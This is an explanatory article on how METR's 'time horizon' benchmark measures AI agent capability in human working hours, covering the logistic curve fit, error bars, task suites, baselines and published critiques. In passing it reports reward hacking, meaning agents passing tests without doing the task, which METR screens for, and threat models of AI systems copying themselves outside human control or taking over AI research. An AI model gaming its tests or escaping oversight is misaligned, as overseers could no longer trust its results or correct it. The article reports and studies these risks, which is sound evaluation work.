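# How benchmarks measure the unsupervised working time of AI agents, and whether they shape deployment

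## What does it mean to say an AI agent can work unsupervised for hours?

An AI agent is an AI model that works in a loop with software tools, so that it can take many steps toward a goal instead of giving a single answer. The most familiar ones are coding agents, which read a folder of program files, change them and test the result. Since 2025, the best-known measure of what agents can do has been a number of hours. When a news story reports that a new model can handle five-hour tasks, the five hours are nearly always the time a skilled human would need for the same work. How long the agent itself runs and how long people leave it unsupervised are two separate quantities.

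The measure comes from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), an independent non-profit that tests what the most advanced AI models can do and what dangers might follow. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced it as the "time horizon". Another important evaluator is the UK AI Security Institute, a government research organisation that was founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed in 2025. It tests models, sometimes before release, for abilities that affect national security, such as hacking.

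### Agents, scaffolds and benchmarks

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, acknowledges in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) that there is no agreed definition of an agent. Its working definition is an AI system with tools that let it act, for instance by running code or messaging other agents.

A language model by itself only produces text, so it needs software called a scaffold, or harness, to turn that text into action. The scaffold supplies the tools, manages the model's memory and runs the model in a loop. David Rein, a researcher at METR, described this loop in a September 2025 podcast interview, AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*. The model receives its instructions and the current state of its surroundings, such as a list of files, then reasons about what to do and names an action. The scaffold carries out the action and returns the result to the model.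 This repeats until the model signals that the job is finished or reaches a limit on time or text. Rein said models took roughly 10 to 50 actions on METR's longer tasks, with a lot of reasoning before each.

Evaluators therefore score a model and a scaffold together. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page where METR posts its measurements, staff try a new model on a small set of practice tasks, choose a scaffold, and fix failures unrelated to ability before they start the real test.

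Evaluators test an agent with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks on which they count its successes. The tasks that Kwa and colleagues used range from trivial to fairly serious. Identifying which of four files is a shell script takes a person about three seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes. Writing a script that converts data from one format to another takes most of an hour, because the programmer has to work out the conversion rules from examples. One of the longest tasks, speeding up a tool for testing trading strategies by a factor of thirty without breaking any of its functions, takes eight hours.

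A computer program marks the attempts, for example by comparing the converted data with the right answer or timing the trading tool. This keeps the testing manageable, since METR runs every task six times, which comes to about a thousand runs per model (people still check the runs that seem to have passed by cheating). Automatic marking also limits what a benchmark can contain. Rein gave the example of creative fiction, where it is hard to write code that checks whether a story is good. One of his colleagues would not call any of METR's tasks "messy", because a program could score every one of them, whereas in real work much of the difficulty lies in finding out what to do. METR's November 2026 update added more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of a report in MIT Technology Review.

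### Four hours, 25 minutes, ten minutes

In a hypothetical example, a firm needs to update the old program that produces its monthly sales report so that it can read a new data format. A skilled programmer who had never seen the code would need four hours. An agent finishes in 25 minutes of work. Its user checks on it after 10 minutes and again after 18, and each time the agent waits while she reads the changes and tells it to continue.

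The task length, meaning the time people need for the job, is four hours and doesn't depend on the agent. The run time, meaning the clock time the agent spends working, is 25 minutes. The unsupervised stretch is the time a deployed agent works before a person approves, corrects or interrupts it. The two checks split the run into stretches of 10, 8 and 7 minutes, so the longest is 10 minutes.

Any of these can change while the others stay the same. Faster chips might cut the run to 12 minutes, but the job would still be a four-hour task. If the user gives the agent standing permission and steps away, the longest stretch grows from 10 minutes to 25, though the agent is no more capable. An agent that gets stuck can run for six hours, repeating the same steps, and deliver nothing. An agent that watches an inbox and flags urgent messages might go a whole weekend without anyone stepping in, though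 no single message would take a person more than a minute.

Anthropic tracks how long its coding agent, Claude Code, works unsupervised by measuring turn duration, which is the time from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. Anthropic calls this an imperfect proxy for autonomy. More ambitious assignments lengthen turns, but a shorter turn can also be a sign of progress, because a more capable model can finish the same work sooner and an agent that splits the work among several subagents may finish sooner still.

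Headlines often conflate the three. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* uses a METR figure without specifying that the hours are human ones. The title of TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* is easier to misread, because it goes on with "on their own". Both parts of that title are defensible, since the article explains that the two to four hours are an estimate of human work and that OpenAI was counting tasks its agents completed without human intervention. But a reader who combines them will conclude that the agents run alone for two to four hours, when those figures don't include any run time. In the sales-report example, a headline written this way would describe 25 minutes of work with two interruptions as a "four-hour task".

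### What METR's number is not

An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured by how long the task takes a human, at which METR predicts that the agent will succeed half the time. METR gets the prediction from a curve fitted to the agent's successes and failures. The time horizon is not the length of time that the agent can act on its own, as METR explains in the first of the frequently asked questions on its results page. If the agent in the example has a 50% time horizon of four hours, and the sales-report job resembles METR's tasks, then the agent had roughly even odds of getting the job done, but the time horizon gives no information about the 25 minutes.

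METR's reasoning is partly that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. They need to look up fewer things and take fewer actions, often writing in one go code that a programmer would build up by trial and error. Many also produce code faster than a person can. METR doesn't publish exact run times because they vary greatly with the agent's set-up and the company that serves the model.

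The figure measures difficulty, with human time as the unit. In a later note on the measure's limits, one of the original paper's main authors said much the same (METR, 2026). The note defines AI systems' time horizon as "the amount of serial human labor they can replace" with a 50% success rate.

The popular reading has some basis, because nobody helps the agent during the test. Anthropic describes the test as an idealized setting without human interaction or real-world consequences. The agent is therefore unsupervised for the whole run, but such a test can't show how well it works with a supervisor. As of January 2026, METR had no tasks that involved repeated exchanges with a person. According to the note, METR's tasks therefore didn't determine whom an agent with a three-year time horizon could replace. It might be someone who works on a three-year project with ordinary feedback from a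 manager, or someone who does the whole project alone.

A four-hour horizon also doesn't mean that people can hand over every job shorter than four hours. A 50% chance of success is poor for work that somebody has to rely on. For some tasks, where reliability is critical and errors are hard to spot, METR says automation would be justified only at a success rate of 98% or more. Longer horizons may also save less supervision than expected. An agent that needs half as many interventions will probably fail in more complicated ways, so each intervention will take more work. The user in the example might drop one of her two checks and find that the other takes twice as long.

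### A thousand one-hour problems

METR measures the hours of human work in each task, so an agent cannot reach a higher number by doing more tasks of the same length. If an agent solves 1,000 mathematics problems that take a person an hour each, it has done 1,000 hours of human labour, but METR counts this as a one-hour task done 1,000 times.

A task has to be a coherent, self-contained unit of work that nobody could trivially split into independent pieces. A set of a thousand problems doesn't count as one long task, because a thousand people, or a thousand copies of an agent, could each take one problem and finish within the hour. METR treats a search for particular facts in ten million words of text the same way, since many readers could divide up the pages. Its typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair brings up new problems that make sense only to someone who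 knows what has already failed. Adding people doesn't help much there, which is why the word "serial" matters in the definition above.

The sales-report job counts as a four-hour task if the programmer has to understand the old code before she can change it, and if one change affects the next. Misreading the old program in the first half hour can ruin all the later work. If the firm had instead asked for sixteen unrelated spreadsheets to be tidied, at 15 minutes each, a person would also need four hours, but the task length would be 15 minutes because a mistake in one spreadsheet doesn't affect the others. An agent could tidy all sixteen unsupervised over an afternoon and would have shown only that it can tidy a spreadsheet.

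### Why evaluators count in human hours

Models do badly on an ordinary benchmark when it is new, but developers improve them until scores reach the maximum, or as near to it as errors in the tasks allow. Evaluators call this saturation. They then write a harder benchmark, and its scores have no common scale with the old ones. Kwa and colleagues wanted to put GPT-2, a 2019 model that could do little more than continue a text, on the same chart as the agents of 2025. The time a task takes a human makes this possible because it can be measured for a three-second question as well as for a day of engineering.

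Evaluators could also measure difficulty by asking people to rate how hard a task is, or by recording what share of people succeed at it. In the AXRP interview, Rein objected that these measures mostly capture expertise, which other benchmarks already cover. Models could by then solve olympiad mathematics problems that almost no one can solve, yet they still struggled with errands not much harder than booking a flight. He wanted a measure of whatever the models lacked, something closer to the number of actions a task requires.

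Daniel Filan, who interviewed Rein, gave a good counterexample. Multiplying two two-digit numbers by hand takes a couple of minutes, and so does solving a simple differential equation, for people who know how. Measured by human time, the two tasks are equally difficult, though surely in some sense they aren't. Rein more or less accepted this as a consequence of leaving expertise out of the measure, and he called the question open. *The “Length” of “Horizons”*, a critical essay on the measure, shows the same limitation when it describes the method as ranking tasks by the time they take humans, then ranking models by the "difficulty", in this sense, of the tasks they can complete.

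The tasks that are hard for machines may also differ from those that are hard for people. Rein, arguing against a scale based on wages, gave the example of clerks who once multiplied ten-digit numbers for a living. Their work looked expensive to replace until calculators did it almost instantly. The example seems to count against a scale based on hours too. Human time is a useful scale only to the extent that agents fail more often on tasks that take people longer, and data has to show whether they do.

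People are interested in long tasks because they fear what agents might do if they could complete them. Breaking into a computer network, for example, usually takes a chain of steps, each dependent on the last. Kwa and colleagues mention AI systems that develop weapons autonomously, and systems that copy themselves and adapt outside human control. METR's main worry, as Rein described it, is that AI systems could take over much of the labour of AI research. Progress might then speed up sharply, power could become concentrated in whichever organisation got there first, and the usual ways of checking that a system is safe might stop working before anyone noticed. He added that a shortage of computing power or data could hold this back.

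This concern has since become more central to METR's work. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes an 11-week METR investigation of AI research inside Anthropic, which ended in a report in November 2026. Later that month, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented METR's evaluations of public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, with the same question in mind. A year earlier, Rein had suggested a rough threshold of a 40-hour time horizon, or one working week. He thought it at least plausible that people could delegate weeks of work to AI systems at that level, but said that METR did not yet have nearly as good an answer as it wanted.

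## How is a time horizon calculated, and how much depends on the curve?

METR derives the curve behind a time horizon from a table of passes and failures. Each row records one agent's attempt at one task, along with the task's length, which METR mostly measures by paying people to do the task and timing them. Building the table is largely careful record-keeping, and critics mainly dispute how METR uses it afterwards.

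METR's current task suite, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228 tasks. Sixty-six are one-step questions from SWAA that take a person seconds. Another 157, from HCAST, are mostly software, machine-learning and security problems that take between a minute and about 30 hours. The last five, from RE-Bench, are machine-learning research problems that METR rates at eight hours each.

### From runs to passes and failures

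METR's staff choose and adjust the scaffold using practice tasks separate from the test, so that they don't tune it to the test. They choose among several scaffolds, including the developers' own Claude Code and Codex, and these can differ a lot. METR's basic scaffold runs each command the model writes. Kwa and colleagues describe a more elaborate scaffold, Triframe, in which the model proposes three commands that follow a plan and three that ignore it, then rates all six twice. The scaffold runs the command with the best average rating.

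The agent attempts each task six times (eight in the original paper), within limits on time and on the amount of text it may process. METR staff then check that the text limit was high enough and look for reward hacking, which means getting a passing score without doing the task as intended. Language models and keyword searches flag suspicious runs, staff flag others by hand, and several people review the flagged runs before METR changes any scores. An evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks.

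METR counts every run as a pass or a fail, so tasks scored on a scale need a threshold. For HCAST, it is the score that the human test-takers were aiming for, and for RE-Bench, it is the average score of people who worked on the problem for seven to nine hours. Using a threshold discards information about partial success. When Kwa and colleagues kept the partial scores, the 50% horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly two hours instead of about one. They think the higher figure is too high, because averaging a score of 50% is easier than matching a person half the time.

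METR also adjusts for related tasks. HCAST groups its tasks into families, such as building crosswords of different sizes, and an agent that can build one crossword can probably build the others. METR therefore weights each task by 1/√n, where n is the number of tasks in its family, so a family of 16 tasks counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

### The success curve

METR assumes that an agent's chance of success falls smoothly as tasks get longer, along an S-shaped curve called a logistic curve:

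p(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b (log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the time a task takes a human, p(t) is the predicted probability that the agent passes a task of that length, and h is the agent's 50% time horizon. The slope, b, sets how quickly the probability of success falls as tasks get longer, and exp is the exponential function. When t equals h, the difference between the logarithms is zero and the formula gives exactly one half. Logarithms to base 2 count doublings, so going from one minute to two is as big a step as going from four hours to eight. METR fits h and b separately for each agent.

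For an agent with h = 4 hours and b = 0.6, a one-hour task is two doublings shorter than the horizon, so the exponent is −0.6 × 2 = −1.2 and the predicted success rate is 1/(1 + 0.30), or about 77%. A 16-hour task is two doublings longer, and its predicted success rate is about 23%.

Solving the formula for task length gives the 80% horizon. An 80% chance means odds of four to one, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.386. Dividing by 0.6 gives 2.31, so the 80% horizon is 2.31 doublings below four hours, or about 48 minutes. For any success rate p, the horizon is h × 2^(−ln(p/(1−p))/b). This agent's 80% horizon is about a fifth of its 50% horizon, which is typical. Kwa and colleagues found that the 80% horizons of the models they tested were four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons.

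METR chooses the values of h and b that make the observed passes and failures most probable. Each result adds a penalty to a candidate curve, and the penalty is larger the less likely the result is under that curve. A failure adds about 0.7 points if the curve gives a 50% chance of success, but 6.9 points if it gives a 99.9% chance. A few failures on very easy tasks can therefore change the whole curve.

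An agent with a four-hour horizon may reliably pass some four-hour tasks and reliably fail others, rather than having an even chance on each. METR gives the example of an agent running GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take 90 minutes to three hours, it passed about a third every time, failed another third every time, and had mixed results on the rest. Evidently a lot besides length affects how hard a task is for a particular agent.

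The approach comes from item response theory, the statistics behind standardised exams. An exam statistician estimates the difficulty of the questions and the ability of the students together, using only the answers. Kwa and colleagues instead set a task's difficulty equal to the logarithm of the time a human takes to complete it, so an agent's ability is measured in hours. They can also calculate each agent's horizon independently of the others.

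These calculations don't explain why agents fail at longer tasks. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applied METR's method to a collection of mathematical programming problems and found it useful for ranking models, but called the logistic curve "a convenient functional form" and cautioned that the resulting horizons depend on the human baseline and the family of tasks.

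### The error bars

METR calculates its confidence intervals with a method called the bootstrap. A program draws task families at random, so that some appear more than once and others not at all. It draws tasks within those families and runs within those tasks in the same way, then fits the curve again. Kwa and colleagues repeated this 10,000 times and took the middle 95% of the resulting horizons as the confidence interval.

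These intervals are wide. METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. In METR's January 2026 note on the limits of the measure, Thomas Kwa wrote that he had no idea whether the "true" figure was 3.5 hours or 6.5. The interval extends much further above the estimate than below it because the suite has few tasks long enough to show when the agent stops succeeding.

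The critical essay *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* objects that the intervals for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap substantially, although the newer model was obviously more capable. It also objects that METR's chart cuts off the top of the interval for Claude Opus 4.6, which hides how far ahead of the trend the model might be. The complaint about the chart seems fair, but the overlap is less of a problem than it looks because models share much of their error. If METR happened to choose tasks that are easy for machines, for example, every model's horizon would be too long. Comparisons between models are therefore somewhat more precise than the separate intervals suggest, though Kwa still sees little point in caring whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the previous best.

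The intervals also leave out uncertainty in each task's human time, which METR often bases on only a few attempts or a researcher's estimate.

### From horizons to a doubling time

METR next plots each leading model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line to the logarithms:

log₂(horizon) = a + c × (release date)

A straight line fitted to the logarithm of the time horizon means that the horizon grows exponentially. The line's slope, c, is the number of doublings per day, so the doubling time is 1/c days. Kwa and colleagues estimated a doubling time of 207 days, with an interval of 166 to 240 days, for models released between 2019 and 2025. Using 80% horizons instead gave 204 days.

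One can also calculate a doubling time from just two models. Suppose one has a horizon of 60 minutes and another, released 273 days later, has a horizon of 320 minutes. The horizon has grown by a factor of 5.33, or 2.42 doublings, and 273 divided by 2.42 gives a doubling time of about 113 days. This calculation is easy but not very reliable, because errors of a factor of two are normal for METR's measurements. If the later model's real horizon were 160 minutes, the doubling time would be 193 days, and if it were 640 minutes, the doubling time would be 80 days.

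Fitting a line to many models averages out some of this error. Error shared by all the models matters even less to the trend, since a mistake that doubled every horizon would move the whole line up without changing its slope. This is why METR trusts the trend more than any single model's horizon.

### Two parameters for the whole curve

The curve for each agent has only two adjustable numbers, so METR can't fit the results on short and long tasks separately. As a result, doing better on very hard tasks can lower an agent's 80% horizon, as Kwa acknowledges in METR's January note. Suppose the agent with the four-hour horizon starts to pass more 16-hour tasks, and the best fit changes to h = 5 hours and b = 0.5. Its predicted success on 16-hour tasks rises from 23% to 30%, but its 80% horizon falls from 48 minutes to 44. The 80% horizon falls because the curve flattens to fit the results on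 long tasks, even though the agent hasn't become worse at 45-minute tasks.

Jonas Moss went further in *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* (2026), arguing that METR's 80% horizons are roughly ten times too long. He fitted an item-response model in which tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty. An 80% horizon can then mean either the length at which the agent passes 80% of the time on a task of average difficulty for that length, or the length at which it has an 80% chance of passing a randomly chosen task. The second is shorter because, at that level of success, hard tasks lower the average more than easy ones raise it. METR had published an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Moss got 21 minutes for the average task and 0.8 minutes for the random one.

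Moss first thought METR was calculating the version for the average task. Kwa and Alexander Barry, a statistician who works with METR, replied that METR's curve is closer to the random-task version. METR fits the curve to all the runs at a given length, including those on hard tasks, so variation in difficulty already flattens it. Moss withdrew his description of METR's method but defended his lower figures. Barry had built a similar model, and its 80% horizons for recent models were about twice as long as METR's. Barry suspected that Moss's were lower because Moss had pooled tasks with measured human completion times and tasks with estimated ones.

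Two re-analyses of largely the same data differ from METR's results in opposite directions. Kwa has called the 80% horizon "kind of an afterthought", and the published figures are probably best read as rough.

### Why there is no 99% horizon

Many employers would care more about a 99% horizon than a 50% one, but the 99% horizon depends mostly on the assumed shape of the curve. For the agent with h = 4 hours and b = 0.6, the formula gives a 99% horizon of about 71 seconds. If b were 0.7, the 99% horizon would be about two and a half minutes, more than twice as long, while the 80% horizon would only rise from 48 minutes to 61.

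More data could fix this, but METR would need a lot of it. An agent that passes 14 out of 14 tasks may have a true success rate of 99%, but an agent with a true rate of 95% would also pass all 14 about half the time. Kwa estimates in METR's January note that measuring a 99% horizon would take around 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task length. If the tasks are too alike, they may not include the kind that the agent would fail in actual use.

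The tasks would also have to be almost free of faults. If 2% of them were broken or unfair, no agent could score above 98%, and METR would estimate every model's 99% horizon as zero. METR adds that many of the tasks would have to be very short, which makes them harder to design and time. It expects horizons at higher reliability to follow a similar trend because the 50% and 80% trends are similar. That similarity is weaker evidence than it seems, since both horizons are calculated from the same two-parameter curve.

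### Fourteen tasks

The best-known criticism of the method is about the number of tasks. In December 2025, the pseudonymous critic shash42 pointed out in *How to game the METR plot* that the leading models of that year had horizons between one and four hours. METR's original suite had only 14 tasks of that length.

A few tasks can change a model's estimated horizon. METR put Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50% horizon at 59 minutes, even though the model passed about 60% of the tasks between one and two hours long. It passed none of the six tasks between two and four hours long, which were mostly hacking contests, and those failures lowered the fitted curve. shash42 guessed that Anthropic had been cautious about training the model to hack.

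With so few tasks, passing one or two more can noticeably lengthen a model's horizon. METR's collaborators had published descriptions of the HCAST tasks, so a developer could buy or generate similar ones for training. shash42 didn't accuse anyone of doing this on purpose. Developers were working on programming, machine learning and hacking anyway, so a benchmark made of those subjects would overstate progress in other fields.

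shash42 also suspected that the exponential trend came almost automatically from the logistic curve. Using only each model's overall score, a fixed slope and the list of task lengths, without knowing which tasks a model had passed, shash42 could reproduce the trend.

A METR employee, speaking personally, replied in the comments that the logistic curve did not cause the exponential trend, since a crude straight-line fit gave the same result. The employee attributed the trend to the suite's task lengths being spread fairly evenly on a logarithmic scale and to models' raw scores rising at a roughly steady rate. Another commenter had earlier dropped the logistic curve and estimated success at each length only from tasks of similar length. The uncertainty intervals widened because each estimate used fewer tasks, but the overall trend remained. shash42 was largely persuaded, and said that the overlap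 between the subjects METR's tasks cover and developers' priorities was the more serious problem.

The employee's explanation depends heavily on the logarithmic scale. One commenter pointed out that Claude Opus 4.5 had a raw score of 75% and GPT-5 had 70%, and that the conversion to human time turned this five-point difference into roughly a doubling of the horizon. Someone who doubts that human time is a good measure of difficulty has little reason to consider that doubling meaningful.

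Kwa agreed that the limited number and range of tasks was one of the main problems. METR has since enlarged the suite from about 170 tasks to 228, but agents have improved too, and longer tasks are now in short supply. In March 2026, METR found that the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes without the public tasks. Nearly all of the drop came from RE-Bench. On four of its problems, Opus 4.6 passed nearly all of its runs, while the previous model, Opus 4.5, had passed between none and half. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and simple checks turned up no sign that the model had memorised them. The improvement may well be real, but a handful of problems shouldn't change the estimate by almost five hours.

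### How much METR's own choices change the result

That comparison comes from *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (Barry, METR, 2026), a longer audit that followed the discovery of a mistake. Until 3 March 2026, METR's fitting program penalised steep slopes. This technique, called regularisation, is meant to keep a curve from following noise too closely, but it made every curve slightly too shallow. A strong agent passes most of the shorter tasks, and a shallower curve fitted to those passes reaches 50% at a longer task length. Removing the penalty lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. The penalty had also tended to make weak agents' 50% horizons too short, and it had generally shortened 80% horizons.

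Barry then tried other choices that would have been just as reasonable, and compared their effects.

| Source of uncertainty | Effect on 50% horizons | Effect on 80% horizons |
|---|---|---|
| Which tasks are in the suite | Often a factor of 2 in either direction | Included in the published intervals |
| Shape of the success curve | Up to 35% shorter for recent models | Up to 100% longer |
| Leaving out public tasks | Usually within 5–10%, but 40% shorter for Claude Opus 4.6 | Shorter for most recent models |
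| Errors in human times | Perhaps 30% shorter for the best models, possibly anywhere from 0 to 60% | Perhaps 20% longer, possibly anywhere from 0 to 50% |
| Capping task lengths at 8 hours | 10–15% shorter for recent models | Smaller effect |
| Dropping the family weights or the SWAA tasks | Under 10% | Under 10% |

Most of these changes shorten recent 50% horizons, but usually not enough to move them outside the published intervals. Barry thinks the choice of tasks matters more than any choice about the analysis.

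In one experiment, he took the record of Claude Opus 4.6, which then had the longest 50% horizon, and changed every failure on a task under 15 minutes into a pass. Although this could only improve the record, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon nearly doubled to more than two hours. This happened because the fitting method heavily penalizes surprising failures. A steep curve predicts almost certain success on short tasks, so an occasional failure there counts strongly against it, and the program fits a shallower curve that reaches 50% later. When those failures are removed, the best-fitting curve is steeper.

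Barry also tried eleven other ways of drawing the curve. One capped success at 99.5% to allow for slips, and several assumed no particular formula. For Opus 4.6, the reasonable methods gave estimates that differed by a factor of about 1.5 for the 50% horizon and 2 for the 80% horizon. He then tested how well each method predicted an agent's results on a family of tasks left out of the fit. A logistic curve with one slope shared by all agents, which is simpler than METR's own method, made the best predictions. This suggests that METR has too little data to estimate a separate slope for each agent.

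Barry was least sure about the human times. He estimated that four out of five timed attempts come within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and four out of five estimated times within a factor of four. With errors that large, the longest times are likely to be overestimates, which lengthen the horizons of the best agents. Barry added more random error to the times, recorded how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to zero error. This reduced Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes. The same method applied to three other curves gave between 6 hours 49 minutes and 7 hours 51 minutes, so some of the disagreement between curves had come from errors in the times. He warned against relying on these figures, because the added error sometimes left the horizon unchanged and sometimes more than doubled it.

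### A flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

METR's formula assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. A more flexible curve could test this, such as a spline, which joins several smooth pieces. Kwa recommended one in January to anyone with enough tasks. He said METR hadn't used one partly because it had too few tasks to fit more parameters, and partly because it wanted a method that was easy to understand. METR also runs around 300,000 fits to reproduce its results, so a slower method would be inconvenient. Barry tried a separate spline for each agent, but these predicted no better than the logistic curve.

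*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) deals with the shortage of data by fitting a single spline to all 26 models in METR's data. The spline converts human time into difficulty for an AI. Over most of the range it is close to METR's straight line, but between 2 and 30 minutes it is nearly flat, so a half-hour task in the suite is barely harder for an agent than a two-minute one. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

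They also built an item-response model in which each task has its own difficulty and which accounts for an agent's tendency to get the same result each time it repeats a task. In METR's data, 83% of the sets of repeated runs were all passes or all failures, whereas a model that treats the runs as independent would predict about 60%. Because repeated runs contain less information than their number suggests, the new model gives them less weight.

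Nguyen and Fithian tested both statistical models on task families left out of the fit, and both beat Barry's shared-slope logistic on all 12 measures. Much of the gain came from six AI models that METR had given horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of their new horizons fall outside METR's intervals. For the strongest AI models the curves nearly coincide, so the correction changes earlier results more than the latest ones. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

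Item-response models also give each agent an ability score, which has no natural unit. After rescaling, these scores match METR's published horizons almost perfectly, and visibly better than the new horizons do. By assuming a straight line, METR may have measured ability fairly well and slightly mislabeled it as a time horizon. This may not continue if METR adds longer tasks. Another flat stretch in the curve beyond 30 hours could make horizons rise sharply after only a small gain in ability, and a straight-line model would not show the jump.

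### Exponential or S-curve?

A separate dispute concerns the trend in time horizons across models. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-curve to the horizons of 15 leading models released up to November 2025. Growth on such a curve looks exponential at first, slows after an inflection point, and levels off at a ceiling. They put the inflection point at 6 June 2025.

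Ge and colleagues' S-curve fit the data much better than METR's exponential, with a mean squared error of 27 against 340. But the comparison favours the S-curve, because they measured errors in the horizons themselves, while METR fits the logarithms. Suppose a curve predicts 120 minutes for a model whose measured horizon is 100 minutes, and two minutes for a model whose measured horizon is one. In raw minutes, the first squared error is 400 times the second. On a logarithmic scale, the second error is larger, because the prediction is twice the measured horizon. A fit to raw horizons therefore depends almost entirely on the latest few models, which have the longest horizons. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair, that their curves have more parameters, and that they tested them on the same data they had fitted. They also consider continued exponential growth plausible,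 and wanted to show how fragile the forecasts are.

METR replies that nobody can estimate an S-curve's ceiling from its early part. That part looks like an exponential, so small differences in the data can give very different ceilings. METR also says it has seen no sign of growth slowing.

New measurements also count against the simple S-curve. Such a curve levels off at twice its height at the inflection point. METR's figures on either side of June 2025 were about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 and 137 minutes for GPT-5, which implies a ceiling of roughly four hours. Less than two weeks after the paper's date, METR added Claude Opus 4.6, whose corrected horizon is about 12 hours. Barry's lowest adjusted figure for that model is still above five hours.

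The paper's other model is harder to rule out. It multiplies an S-curve for an AI model's basic abilities by another for reasoning, the step-by-step problem-solving that developers have trained into models since OpenAI's o1 in 2024. In this account, growth looked exponential because reasoning began to improve rapidly just as basic abilities were levelling out, and growth will stop unless there is another breakthrough of the same size. The fitted inflection points are November 2024 for basic abilities and June 2026 for reasoning.

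Moss also couldn't tell from the data which curve was right. In his item-response model, an exponential, two faster-than-exponential curves and one that levels off all fitted about equally well but gave very different forecasts. The exponential reached a one-month horizon in September 2028 on average and one of the faster curves in November 2027, while the levelling curve almost never reached it. Kwa objected that Moss had left out the oldest models, whose horizons would probably fit some of these curves badly. Moss added them in an update to *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, and the four curves still fitted about equally well.

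More measurements may not show which of these curves is right. The forecasts from METR's exponential and from the two-part model of Ge and colleagues only separate around July 2026, and METR had already warned in May 2026 that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

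## How do evaluators find out how long a task takes a person?

METR pays people to attempt tasks and times them. It calls each timed attempt a baseline and the people baseliners. For the original paper, Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 baselines totaling 2,529 hours, but they still had to estimate the length of 21 of their roughly 170 tasks.

### Where the tasks come from

The questions in SWAA (Software Atomic Actions) take a person 30 seconds at most. One asks which of four files most likely contains a password, and the choices are credentials.txt, installation_notes.txt, main.py and launcher_win.exe. METR wrote SWAA because its other tasks start at about a minute, which is too long for models as weak as GPT-2 and GPT-3. METR didn't run any AI model on the questions while drafting them, to avoid favouring questions that are easy for models. It began with 71 questions and dropped the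 five that more than one person got wrong.

One of the easiest tasks in HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) is to look up a simple fact on Wikipedia. A much harder one, which takes an expert several hours, is to fix a subtle bug in PyTorch, a machine-learning library. Each task comes with instructions, usually a sentence to a few paragraphs long, and some starting files.

The research problems in RE-Bench have no set point at which they are finished. People get eight hours to score as high as they can. In one problem, they build a model from a restricted set of components, without using division or exponentiation, to predict text as well as possible.

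Human completion times are useful for measuring agents only if people and agents do the same tasks under the same conditions. METR therefore gives both the same computer environment and tools. The HCAST tasks can be solved by typing text into a command line, because tasks that depended on images would mostly test vision, a weak point of current models. The instructions and files also have to contain nearly everything a competent outsider needs. At least one person has completed each task, which shows that the task is possible. Often this person was a METR employee working under looser conditions, and Kwa and colleagues left those employees' attempts out of the baselines.

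An agent also has an unfair advantage if the answer was in its model's training data. METR keeps most HCAST tasks private for this reason. Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, checked how well this worked for the original suite. He could identify 35 of its 46 HCAST task families. Eleven consisted of tasks with public solutions, and another ten consisted of public tasks without public solutions.

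Fairness is harder to guarantee in the choice of tasks. Like most benchmark makers, METR mainly writes tasks that models can't do yet but might manage in a year or two. Thomas Kwa acknowledges in METR's January 2026 note on the measure's limits that this could bias the selection, even though staff try to make each task equally fair to humans and machines.

### What changed in Time Horizon 1.1

METR released Time Horizon 1.1 in January 2026, with 60 more HCAST tasks than the original suite's 97 and two fewer RE-Bench problems. METR added tasks that take people longer and removed some flawed ones, according to the forum post *METR Time Horizons*. The number of tasks estimated to take eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

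METR (2026) had no rigid criteria for choosing the new tasks, and said in its announcement that they probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones. Changing the suite also cut the estimated doubling time since 2024 by about a fifth, from 109 days to 89. METR considered the new suite better overall and worth a slight change in what it was measuring. But even the enlarged suite was nearly saturated a month later, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026).

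### The baseliners

METR hired professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity for HCAST and RE-Bench. These professionals had about five years of relevant experience on average, and most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. METR recorded their screens and voices to check for cheating, which on HCAST included using forbidden AI tools. For the SWAA questions, METR used its own employees and a special web app, because the normal set-up adds seconds or tens of seconds to each attempt, which is too much for a question that takes two seconds.

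According to Witkin, people earned $50 to $100 an hour and could receive two bonuses. Anyone who succeeded at a task received half their hourly rate multiplied by the average time people spent on it. Whoever succeeded fastest also received their full hourly rate multiplied by that average.

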